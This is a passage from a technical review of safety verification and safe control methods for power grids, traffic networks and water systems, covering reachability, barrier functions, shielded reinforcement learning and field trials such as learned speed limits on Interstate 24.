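Here δ is the angle of the generator's rotor relative to a reference that turns at the grid's frequency, M is its inertia, D is its damping, and P is the power from its turbine. Each neighbour j pulls on the rotor through a line of strength a_j. *Transient Stability Analysis of Power Grids* (Aschenbruck, Esterhuizen and Streif, 2021) gives an example in which P is 0.4 and a single line has a strength of 0.8. If the neighbour's angle stays at zero, the rotor rests at 30°, because 0.8 sin 30° = 0.4. At 60° the line pulls with 0.69 and brings the rotor back towards 30°. Past 150° the pull drops below 0.4, so the turbine speeds up a rotor that was turning at the grid's frequency, and the generator falls out of step. This can happen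 within seconds of a short circuit.

A grid must also survive the loss of any single component, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call this the N−1 rule. Operators work out in advance the limits that keep the grid secure after each such loss, because the system is too large and complex to analyse during operation (Lee and Turitsyn, 2017, *Dynamic Polytopic Template Approach to Robust Transient Stability Assessment*).

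Engineers usually check these limits by simulation. One program quickly screens a long list of possible faults, and a slower one simulates the doubtful cases in detail. In *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that random sampling requires knowing how likely each disturbance is, but engineers may know only a range for many renewable sources.

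### Enclosing every swing after a fault

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability could cover every trajectory instead of a sample of them, but only for very small grids. Zhang and colleagues put its limit at four state variables, which a swing-equation model of two generators already uses. Forward reachability methods can handle more, but according to the review, their computation grows with the fifth power of the number of variables, so doubling that number would take 32 times as much computation.

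Lee and Turitsyn designed a forward method that needs less computation. They enclose the possible states in a polytope and move it forward by 0.1 s by solving a linear program for each face. The sine in the swing equation isn't linear, so they bound it between straight lines.

The choice of faces matters because generators swing back and forth as they settle, and a box around swinging states can keep growing, like the square around the pendulum in the section on reachability. A shape with more faces fits more tightly. In a two-bus example, the swing decays at a rate of 0.153 per second and turns at 0.433 radians per second. The enclosing shape shrinks along with the swing if

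tan(π/m) < 0.153 / 0.433,

where m is the number of faces around the plane of the swing. Nine faces are too few and ten are enough.

If the polytope shrinks until it fits inside a small region around the operating point that no trajectory can leave, the grid is stable from every state in the starting polytope. The program stops without proving stability if the possible range of an angle grows beyond 90°. The polytope also gives upper limits on frequencies and angles along the way, whereas sampled simulations always underestimate the largest swing.

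The tests used standard grids with 14 and 39 buses. Each generator had three variables, the third for its internal voltage, and each load drew a fixed current. The solver needed 178 s to cover 25 s of motion on the smaller grid and 424 s to cover 15 s on the larger one. Per second of motion, the larger grid took about four times as long, although it has less than three times as many buses. An ordinary simulation took less than 0.1 s, so more than 4,000 could run in the time the solver needed for its proof on the larger grid.

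Each proof covers one set of starting states after one disturbance, so an N−1 study would need many proofs. The proofs apply to a version of the equations that advances in steps of 0.1 s, and they do not bound how far the continuous motion could differ from that version.

### Analysing one generator at a time

Aschenbruck and colleagues split the grid into single buses and treat the angles of each bus's neighbours as bounded disturbances, much as in the contracts in the previous section. Each generator then has two variables, however large the grid is.

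The method computes an inner and an outer set of states for each bus. If a bus is in its inner set, its angle will stay within its limits whatever the neighbouring buses do. If it is outside its outer set, its angle will break those limits whatever they do. After a fault, the grid is therefore safe if every bus is in its inner set, and it will break a limit if any bus is outside its outer set. Operators would need a detailed simulation only for the remaining cases.

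The larger of two examples had six buses: four generators, a load and a reference bus representing a large outside grid. The generators differed only in damping, which ranged from 0.1 to 3, and all angles had to stay within 90° of the reference. For the generator with the least damping, the inner set was empty. Neighbours that may move in any way within their limits can push this generator at moments that enlarge its swings, and its weak damping can't absorb the energy. In a simulation from one starting state, it exceeded its angle limit.

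An operator can use this result to see which generator needs attention, for example a better excitation system, which can act like extra damping. However, if even one set is empty, the method can't certify any state of the whole grid as safe. The model is also simple, with constant voltages and no line losses.

### Targets that the controls can't reach

Albustami, Taha and Kazma (2026), in *Beyond Binary Controllability*, use reachability to find out what a grid's controls can't do. Suppose a sudden rise in load disturbs the grid, and the operator wants it back at a certain frequency and voltage within 10 s. The researchers compute a margin that is zero if the controls can reach this target. Otherwise, it is minus the distance from the target to the nearest reachable state:

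margin = min over ‖y‖ ≤ 1 of { h(y) − y · ξ }.

Here ξ is the change the controls would have to produce, y is a direction that combines frequencies, voltages and angles, and h(y) is the largest change the controls can produce in that direction. If the controls can raise a frequency by 0.05 Hz in 10 s and the target requires 0.08 Hz, the margin is −0.03 Hz. The target is unreachable if the required change exceeds h(y) in any direction, so the program can prove this without constructing the whole reachable set. The direction also shows which generators or buses fall short.

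The paper tests its methods on linear models of grids with 9, 39, 57 and 200 buses, the largest with 694 variables. On the 9-bus grid, CORA, the standard forward reachability tool, took 13.5 s, while the paper's most accurate method took less than 1 s. CORA failed on the 39-bus and 200-bus grids. In another test on the 200-bus grid, the most accurate method took 18 s. A faster search took 0.33 s when it succeeded, but it came close enough to the accurate answer in only two of five cases.

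The margins worsened as the researchers added load and renewable power, partly because they tightened the limits on the controls at the same time.

A negative margin proves that a recovery plan will fail in the linear model, but a margin of zero doesn't guarantee that the plan is safe, because the method ignores what happens on the way to the target. A line could overload or a voltage could leave its allowed range within the 10 s. Albustami and colleagues leave such limits to future work. A linear model is also accurate only near the operating point, and a severe fault can move the grid far from it.

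### Barrier functions in a direct-current microgrid

*Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (Abdirash and Cui, 2025) uses barrier functions to limit voltage and current, as Chen and colleagues did for frequency. A DC microgrid is a small local grid in which solar panels, batteries and loads share direct current through electronic converters.

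Most such microgrids use *droop control*, in which each converter lowers its voltage as it supplies more current. Droop control is simple, but engineers tune it largely by experience, and it doesn't enforce limits. Abdirash and Cui are also concerned about cyberattacks, citing an FBI warning from July 2024 that attackers could remotely take over the converters in people's homes. Cutting the communication links can't disable a controller that uses only local measurements.

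Each converter therefore solves its own quadratic program. If a source's voltage v must stay between v_min and v_max, a natural choice is h = (v − v_min)(v_max − v), which is positive inside the band and zero at either limit. Abdirash and Cui state their condition in terms of 1/h, but it is equivalent to

dh/dt + βh³ ≥ 0.

This is the barrier condition from earlier sections with α(h) = βh³, so a converter close to a limit can approach it only very slowly.

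A second constraint makes the microgrid settle at its operating point. Each part has an energy function that grows with its distance from that point, and the converter acts to reduce this function. Power leaving one part enters another, so these exchanges cancel in the sum of the energy functions. If every converter meets its own constraint, the sum falls without communication. The program may relax this constraint but not the barrier condition, so the limits take priority over settling.

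The test microgrid had two sources and one combined load of 1,463 W, about as much as a hair dryer uses. The simulation included each converter's switching, 200,000 times a second, although the model used to design the controller averages it out. The simulation started with the bus at 1 V, far from its operating point of 32 V. The new controller stayed within the limits and settled at 32.3 V. A comparison controller without barrier functions broke the limits and left both converters at 40 V.

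The simulation is a fair test of the controller because it is more detailed than the design model, but it covers only one small circuit and includes no hardware. The quadratic program also sets no limit on the current a source must supply, so the safety proof assumes that the source can supply it.

### Learning to steady the frequency

Conventional generators respond to a change in frequency roughly in proportion to its size. Batteries, solar plants and wind farms connect to the grid through electronic inverters, which could respond in almost any way. Tabas and Zhang write that inverters still respond proportionally, largely because better rules are hard to design. They used reinforcement learning to find a better rule.

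One study used a nine-bus grid model with three generators, three controllable inverters and three varying loads, based on a linear version of the swing equation in steps of 0.05 s. The first step was to compute a controlled-invariant polytope and a simple linear controller that keeps the grid inside it for every load within assumed bounds. At any state in the polytope, the inverter commands that keep the next state inside form a smaller polytope.

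The neural network then has to choose one of these safe commands. It outputs a list v of numbers between −1 and 1, and a formula called the *gauge map* stretches this range to fit the safe commands:

command = linear controller's command + (‖v‖∞ / γ(v)) v,

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest entry of v in absolute value, and γ(v) measures how far v extends toward the edge of the safe commands, with a value of 1 at the edge. Suppose a single inverter may safely supply up to 6 MW more or 2 MW less than the linear controller requests. An output of 0.5 then adds 3 MW, and −0.5 subtracts 1 MW. This is a form of action masking, and it needs no optimisation at run time. Different outputs always give different commands, so the learner doesn't suffer from action aliasing.

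For comparison, Tabas and Zhang trained an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the limits. One limit required rotor angles to stay within 0.1 radians, or about 6°. The penalised policy broke this limit early in training, stayed within it later, and then broke it again in a test. The set-based policy stayed within the limit in a test with the same starting state and disturbances, as it had throughout training. It also had a lower operating cost than the linear controller.

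The penalised policy was trained on only some of the possible disturbances. The comparison includes example runs but no failure rates, so it shows that a penalty can fail but not how often this happens. The set-based policy's guarantee comes from a proof that covers every load within the bounds.

The proof holds for the linear model, although engineers can treat the model's errors as extra disturbances. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in the grid's layout for future work, along with how to split the policy among controllers that each see only part of the grid.

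### A shielded agent on Grid2Op

Lines heat slowly enough to allow larger decisions, such as switching off a line to redirect power. Researchers often study these decisions in Grid2Op, the simulator behind the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. Grid2Op calculates the steady-state power flow at each time step, which is usually five minutes. It doesn't model swinging rotors or changes in frequency, so an agent that does well in it may still choose actions that would make a real grid unstable.

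Agents trained only on reward have performed well in these competitions under normal conditions. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. It rejects the action if any line's loading, its current as a share of its thermal limit, would be too high. An episode ended after 200 steps, or sooner if the grid collapsed. These are the results on a 14-bus grid:

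| Conditions and agent | Episodes | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Interventions per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, no shield | 30 | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal, shield | 30 | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| Normal, random safe actions | 30 | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Line outage, no shield | 20 | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage, shield | 20 | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage, two-level agent with shield | 20 | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

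The shield helped, but it didn't guarantee safety. Under normal conditions, the shielded agent averaged 187.6 of 200 steps over 30 episodes. The total shortfall was 372 steps, so at least two episodes must have ended early. After line outages, the average peak loading with the shield was 1.14, above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce.

A check one step ahead can't prevent this, because the next state can be within the limits even when a later violation is unavoidable, as with the car 30 m from the wall. The shield's fallback is also weak. The main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, but an appendix describes replacing a rejected action with no action. If an outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing may leave it overloaded.

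Another variant is labelled "CBF", for control barrier function, but the paper defines no function h and no limit on how fast a safety margin may shrink. It describes the variant as a veto on unsafe actions, based on a short-horizon simulation, so the variant also can't exclude states from which failure is already unavoidable. When Malik combined it with the two-level agent, the agent survived all 200 steps in 20 episodes, but the veto never intervened. The shield also intervened only about once every four episodes with this agent. The two-level agent's success therefore seems to come mainly from how it chooses actions.

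Malik also ran agents trained on the 14-bus grid on a larger grid without retraining. The paper describes the larger grid in one place as having 59 lines and 37 loads, and in another as having 118 buses. Every variant survived all 200 steps, including the simple agent without a shield. That agent's peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level agent with the veto. The test was too easy to show whether the shield helps on a larger grid.

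All these results come from short runs, since 200 five-minute steps last less than 17 hours. Each result on the 14-bus grid comes from 20 or 30 episodes, with no measure of how much the episodes varied, so chance may explain part of the difference between 164 and 188 steps. The shield also relies on the simulator's own model, and Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute.

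A stronger shield could simulate the proposed action followed by many steps of a backup policy. Malik suggests looking several steps ahead as future work. The shield could also apply the N−1 rule by repeating the check with each line removed in turn, which adds 20 simulations per action on the standard 14-bus grid.

### Obstacles to use by grid operators

*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) lists safe control and certification for energy systems among its research opportunities. The size of the grids tested is one reason to doubt that current methods are ready for operators. Aschenbruck and colleagues cite a 2010 evaluation of stability screening on models with 14,000 buses, 70 times as many as in the largest grid that Albustami and colleagues tested.

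A proof for a whole grid also needs the equations of every device on it, but manufacturers often keep their inverters' control software secret. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate certificate for each device. Many existing certificates of this kind require knowing the grid's operating point, which depends on everything connected to the grid and changes with the load. The new certificates use a function that is zero whenever the device's state stops changing, whatever that state is, so the same certificate can cover a range of operating points.

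A further condition on the network combines the certificates using only fixed-size matrices from each device, which a manufacturer might be able to supply without revealing its software. Yang and colleagues suggest that their approach could inform grid codes, the rules a device must meet to connect. A companion paper applies the theory to grids with 9, 39 and 118 buses. The certificates prove that the grid settles into a steady state, but not that every current and voltage stays within its limits on the way there.

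Changes in the grid's layout add to the work of verifying safety. A grid with 200 lines has 200 possible layouts with one line missing and 19,900 with two missing. Engineers could keep Yang and colleagues' device certificates in every layout but would have to recheck the network condition. A controlled-invariant set for the whole grid, like the one Tabas and Zhang computed, may have to be recomputed from scratch.

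Operators are also responsible for rare events that a proof or test may not cover. None of the guarantees in these studies covers the combination of problems that caused the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, so an operator would still need detailed simulations and conventional protection.

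## What have these methods achieved on traffic and water networks?

Some traffic controllers, unlike the grid controllers, have run outside a simulator. In March 2024 a learned controller began setting speed limits on 17 miles of freeway near Nashville, and a truck with a barrier function filter has driven on a public highway. However, the traffic controllers with the strongest proofs and the water controller described below have run only in simulation.

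### A road as a chain of cells

The *cell transmission model* divides a road into cells and counts the vehicles in each. Coogan and Arcak (2018), in *A Benchmark Problem in Transportation Networks*, give standard values for a two-lane road with cells one mile long and time steps of 30 seconds. In one step, a cell with x vehicles can send at most D(x) vehicles onward and receive at most S(x):

D(x) = min{40, x/2},  S(x) = (320 − x)/6.

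In each step, the number of vehicles that move from one cell to the next is the smaller of what the first can send and what the second can receive. A cell holding 80 vehicles can send up to 40 per step and receive up to 40, which is the most the road can carry. A cell with more than 80 is congested and can accept fewer than 40 per step, so a queue can build up behind it.

Suppose three cells hold 60, 80 and 200 vehicles, 30 more arrive at the first, and the road beyond the third is clear.

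| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles now | 60 | 80 | 200 |
| Can send | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Can receive | 43.3 | 40 | 20 |
| Vehicles that leave | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Vehicles 30 s later | 60 | 90 | 180 |

Cell 3 has room for only 20 of the 40 vehicles that cell 2 could send. Cell 2 ends the step above 80, so the congestion has spread a mile upstream. In most of the traffic studies below, the failure set consists of states like this one. "Safe" in those studies means that the road stays below some density and does not refer directly to crashes.

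The chain is monotone, meaning that adding vehicles to one cell never leaves any cell with fewer. With ten more vehicles in cell 3, cell 2 would end the step with 1.7 more vehicles and cell 3 with 8.3 more. An extra vehicle increases the flow out of its cell by at most half a vehicle per step and reduces the flow in by at most a sixth of a vehicle, so part of the increase always remains. On-ramps that merge into the road preserve monotonicity, which the 1,000-segment freeway certificate in the section on large networks relied on.

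A junction where the road splits can break it. Suppose a cell with 80 vehicles normally sends 20 to each of two branches. If one branch fills up to 260 vehicles, it can receive only 10. Drivers waiting for that branch block those behind them, so the other branch also gets only 10, and having more vehicles on one branch leads to fewer on the other.

### Traffic signals with a proof

Each of these effects still has a fixed direction. *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2014) uses this to design provably correct traffic signal control. A branch receives the most traffic when the links before and after it are as full as possible and its sibling branch is as empty as possible. Two evaluations per link therefore give the exact range of that link's next vehicle count, however many links the network has.

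Their program divides the possible vehicle counts into boxes and works out which boxes the network could enter next under each signal setting. It then uses these transitions to search for a strategy that satisfies rules written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions that must hold "always" or "eventually". The test network had ten links, with a main road that crossed side streets at four intersections. The strategy guarantees that each of the four main-road links eventually has at most 30 vehicles and stays within that limit, and that the side streets keep getting green lights. At one intersection it also holds each green for at least 30 seconds, which could give pedestrians time to cross. In simulation, three of the main-road links occasionally filled up under a fixed alternating schedule.

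The guarantee holds for all arrivals within the assumed bounds, provided that drivers turn in fixed proportions. But "eventually" has no deadline, so drivers on a side street that keeps getting green lights could still wait a long time for each one.

The computation took about 47 minutes for 408 boxes and 16 signal settings. The number of boxes is the obstacle to larger networks, because on a regular grid it grows exponentially with the number of links. In 2018, Coogan and Arcak put the limit of such methods at about ten state variables.

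Later work designs a controller for each part of the road and combines the controllers with assume-guarantee contracts. For four road sections, *Compositional Abstraction-based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems* (2020) reduced computation time from 9 hours 20 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes. *Compositional Synthesis of Symbolic Models for Networks of Switched Systems* (2019) controlled a circular road with 50 cells and 25 signals. Its controller kept every cell below 30 vehicles and never showed a driver more than two red phases in a row, which is more useful than guaranteeing only that the light eventually turns green. *Symbolic Models for Infinite Networks of Control Systems* (2021) considers a road network with infinitely many parts, and the computation for each part took less than 0.01 seconds.

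Controlling a road network part by part can make it somewhat less safe when traffic is random. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) used local controllers to keep a 50-cell road below 20 vehicles per cell, but notes that they don't achieve the highest possible probability of safety for the whole road.

### Limiting what enters the road

A *ramp meter* is a traffic light that limits how many vehicles join a freeway. In Coogan and Arcak's model, a quarter of the vehicles leaving each section of freeway take an exit. If 40 vehicles leave a section, 30 continue, and the next ramp can add 10 to bring the flow back to 40. If 12 vehicles arrive at the ramp in each 30-second step, the meter can keep the freeway uncongested only by holding the extra 2 on the ramp, where the queue grows by 240 vehicles an hour.

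Keeping freeway links at or below their critical density, the equivalent of 80 vehicles here, does not reduce traffic flow in the long run. *A Compartmental Model for Traffic Networks and its Dynamical Behavior* (2014) proves that any steady flow under constant metering is also possible with every link at or below that density. But according to *Ramp metering* (2021), critical density changes over time and is almost impossible to estimate in real time, so a proof based on 80 vehicles may not apply on a day when congestion starts at 70.

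Barrier functions can enforce a density limit without dividing the possible states into boxes. *Constrained Control of PDE Traffic Flow via Spatial Control Barrier Functions* (Block and Stockar, 2025) treats density as a continuous function along the road and defines the barrier function h at each point as the permitted density minus the actual one. A quadratic program then adjusts the speed limit along the road. In a 200-second simulation of a 1 km ring road, a controller that only steered traffic toward a target density exceeded the density limit after about 100 seconds. With the barrier condition added, the controller kept density within the limit and came close to the target.

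The test was easy in some ways, since no cars enter or leave a ring road and the model's drivers obey every speed limit immediately. Block and Stockar also don't prove that the permitted speed limits can always satisfy the condition. Vaid, Chiri and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-based One-side Boundary Control of LWR Traffic Models*, address this question for a road controlled from only one end. They derive conditions under which a controller can both settle the traffic and keep it in the safe set, and they test the controller in simulation.

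### A barrier function filter on a real truck

For a single vehicle the failure set is a collision, as it was for the car and the wall. Alan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, put a filter on a nine-tonne truck that received the position and speed of a vehicle ahead by radio. A faster truck needs a longer gap, so the safe accelerations are all those below some threshold. The quadratic program then reduces to

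u = min{u_safe, u_proposed}.

The proposed acceleration came from a controller that saves fuel on hills.

On a closed track, the truck first followed a recording of another vehicle, so that a fault couldn't cause a crash, and then followed a real vehicle. The gap never reached zero, and the truck used about 18% less energy than with the safe controller alone. In ordinary traffic on Interstate 75, the energy saving was 4.3%, and the safe controller took over at three places. A person steered throughout.

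These runs are good evidence, but not proof, that the filter works on real hardware. Alan and colleagues took u_safe from a cruise controller that earlier experiments had shown to be safe, rather than deriving it from a barrier function. The filter makes the truck only as safe as that controller.

Studies with more vehicles have mostly been done in simulation. In Deshpande and Jankovic (2025), *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, each vehicle uses barrier functions to negotiate its own merge, with no fixed order. Over many random simulations, this method saved energy and improved traffic flow compared with merging in first-come, first-served order.

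### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

The largest field trial took place on a freeway that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*, trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch of road. They then ran the same policy on 67 overhead signs, setting each sign's speed limit between 30 and 70 mph every 30 seconds. The reward is higher for early warnings of slow traffic and for high limits when the road is clear.

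US rules allow the posted limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. *MARVEL* (2023), the simulation study behind the system, penalised violations heavily in training but notes that a penalty can't rule them out. The deployed system therefore uses action masking. It chooses the limit for the sign furthest down the road first, and each earlier sign can show at most 10 mph more than the one after it. Further guards keep limits close to actual traffic speed and within local maximums, and prevent any sign from showing a higher limit than both its neighbours.

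In six months the system made 34 million decisions. On signs with the normal 70 mph maximum, the learned policy's choice took effect unchanged about 98% of the time, but only 86.5% in the eastbound rush hour. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 mph, the system had posted a 30 mph limit in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the earlier rule-based controller. The two had about the same rate of false warnings.

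Because the guards restrict what the signs show, which the system controls completely, they need no model of traffic. This is a large part of why they could be used on a real road, but they do not guarantee anything about traffic density or crashes.

The evidence on crashes is weak. Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which appears to combine two changes. Crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, when the signs showed reduced limits or would have done so, and rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5, at other times. The total hardly changed, from 42.0 a month to 42.3, while traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the rule-based controller ran the signs for more than eight of the twelve months after the launch, so the learned policy's contribution can't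 be determined from these figures.

Learned traffic signals use similar rules. *SafeLight* (2022) turns traffic engineers' safety guidelines into a model that flags unsafe signal changes, and adds it to the learner. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) builds the constraints into a Petri net, a diagram of a system's possible states and the permitted moves between them. Perimeter control uses signals around a district to limit how many vehicles enter it. *Perimeter Control with Heterogeneous Metering Rates for Cordon Signals* (2023) applies reinforcement learning to this task and guides training with traffic physics, which protects less strongly than a hard limit.

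### Tanks, pressure and pump schedules

Water systems pump water up into tanks, and it flows down from there to users. Each metre of height adds about 0.1 bar of pressure. Low pressure can leave upper floors and fire hydrants dry, while high pressure can burst pipes. Pressure also falls along a pipe as the flow increases, so heavy use in one street can lower the pressure in the next.

A *pump schedule* sets when the pumps run and how fast. Pumping can take up to 80% of the energy a municipal water system uses, according to Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*. A full tank lets the operator wait to pump until electricity is cheaper or cleaner.

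Starting to fill a water tank too late has the same effect as braking too late. Suppose a tank must always keep 20 m³ for firefighting, users draw 10 m³ an hour for three hours every morning, and the pump delivers at most 6 m³ an hour. Even with the pump at full capacity, the tank loses 12 m³ over those three hours, so it must hold at least 32 m³ when they begin. If it holds only 25 m³ then, it will fall below the firefighting reserve whatever the pump does.

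### Almost as safe as a trusted controller

Yang and colleagues don't compute a set like this. Their controller, LAOC, follows a learned policy that saves energy, but limits how much more risk it may take than a controller the operator already trusts. In their tests, the risk in each hour is a weighted sum of the squared difference between the tank's level and a target and the square of the energy used. At every hour, LAOC must satisfy

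R ≤ (1 + λ) R†,

where R is the risk accumulated so far and R† is what the trusted controller would have accumulated with the same water demand. LAOC finds R† by simulating a second tank under the trusted controller. With λ = 0.5, the real tank may accumulate up to 50% more risk.

A fixed blend of the two policies can't guarantee this. If the learned policy has a weight of 0.2 and its output is 30 m³ too high, the blend pumps 6 m³ too much, and a large enough error would break any limit.

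Checking the accumulated risk before each action also fails. Suppose the risk excludes the energy term and both tanks are 2 m³ above target. Each tank has a risk of 4, and the limit is 6. Pumping changes only the next hour's level, so any action passes the check. The trusted controller then returns its tank to target and adds no risk, so the limit stays at 6. The learned policy leaves the real tank 5 m³ above target, which raises its total risk to 4 + 25 = 29, and no later action can undo the violation.

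LAOC therefore keeps part of the allowance in reserve:

R + q g² ≤ (1 + λ) R†,

where g is the gap between the two tanks' levels after the action. For this simple tank with N hours left, q = (1 + 1/λ)N is enough. LAOC can always start copying the trusted controller, and the gap then stays at g because both tanks gain and lose the same amounts. If the trusted tank is d away from its target, the real tank's risk in that hour is at most

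(d + g)² ≤ (1 + λ)d² + (1 + 1/λ)g².

The limit grows by the first term on the right, and the reserve covers the second. In the example with ten hours left, LAOC would allow a gap of only 0.26 m³. If the learned policy's action would create a larger gap, LAOC uses the closest permitted action or blends in just enough of the trusted action to stay within the limit.

This guarantee holds for any demand, however large, because both tanks face the same demand. But it doesn't ensure that the tank avoids a failure set. If demand is so high that the trusted controller would run its tank dry, LAOC's tank may run dry too without violating the guarantee. The limit also applies to a running total, so small deviations over most of a day can leave room for one large deviation. Suppose LAOC copies a trusted controller that keeps its tank 4 m³ below target for 23 hours. With λ = 0.5, LAOC may then let the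 tank fall to 11.8 m³ below target in the last hour. An operator who needs a fixed reserve for firefighting would have to add a separate limit.

The tests simulated 20 buildings over a year, each with an 80 m³ rooftop tank and a target of 40 m³. The constrained learner in the table was trained to keep its average risk no higher than the trusted controller's.

| Controller | Average energy cost | Average carbon emissions | Worst-case risk score |
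| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted controller | $7,344 | 17,994 kg | 2.04 |
| LAOC, λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 17,037 kg | 2.76 |
| LAOC, λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 16,526 kg | 3.40 |
| Constrained learner | $6,584 | 16,820 kg | 4.60 |
| Learned policy alone | $6,169 | 16,123 kg | 6.17 |

LAOC never broke its limit, while the learned policy and the constrained learner often did. With λ = 0.4, it saved about 40% as much on energy costs as the learned policy. The choice of trusted controller matters at least as much as λ. Another trusted controller in the tests cost almost the same as the one in the table and had a risk score of only 1.14, but it needs an accurate forecast of the next hour's demand.

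The simulated tanks had no pipes between them and no pressure limits. In a city network, LAOC would have to simulate a second copy of all the connected tanks and pipes, and the reserve would have to allow for gaps that spread from one tank to another.
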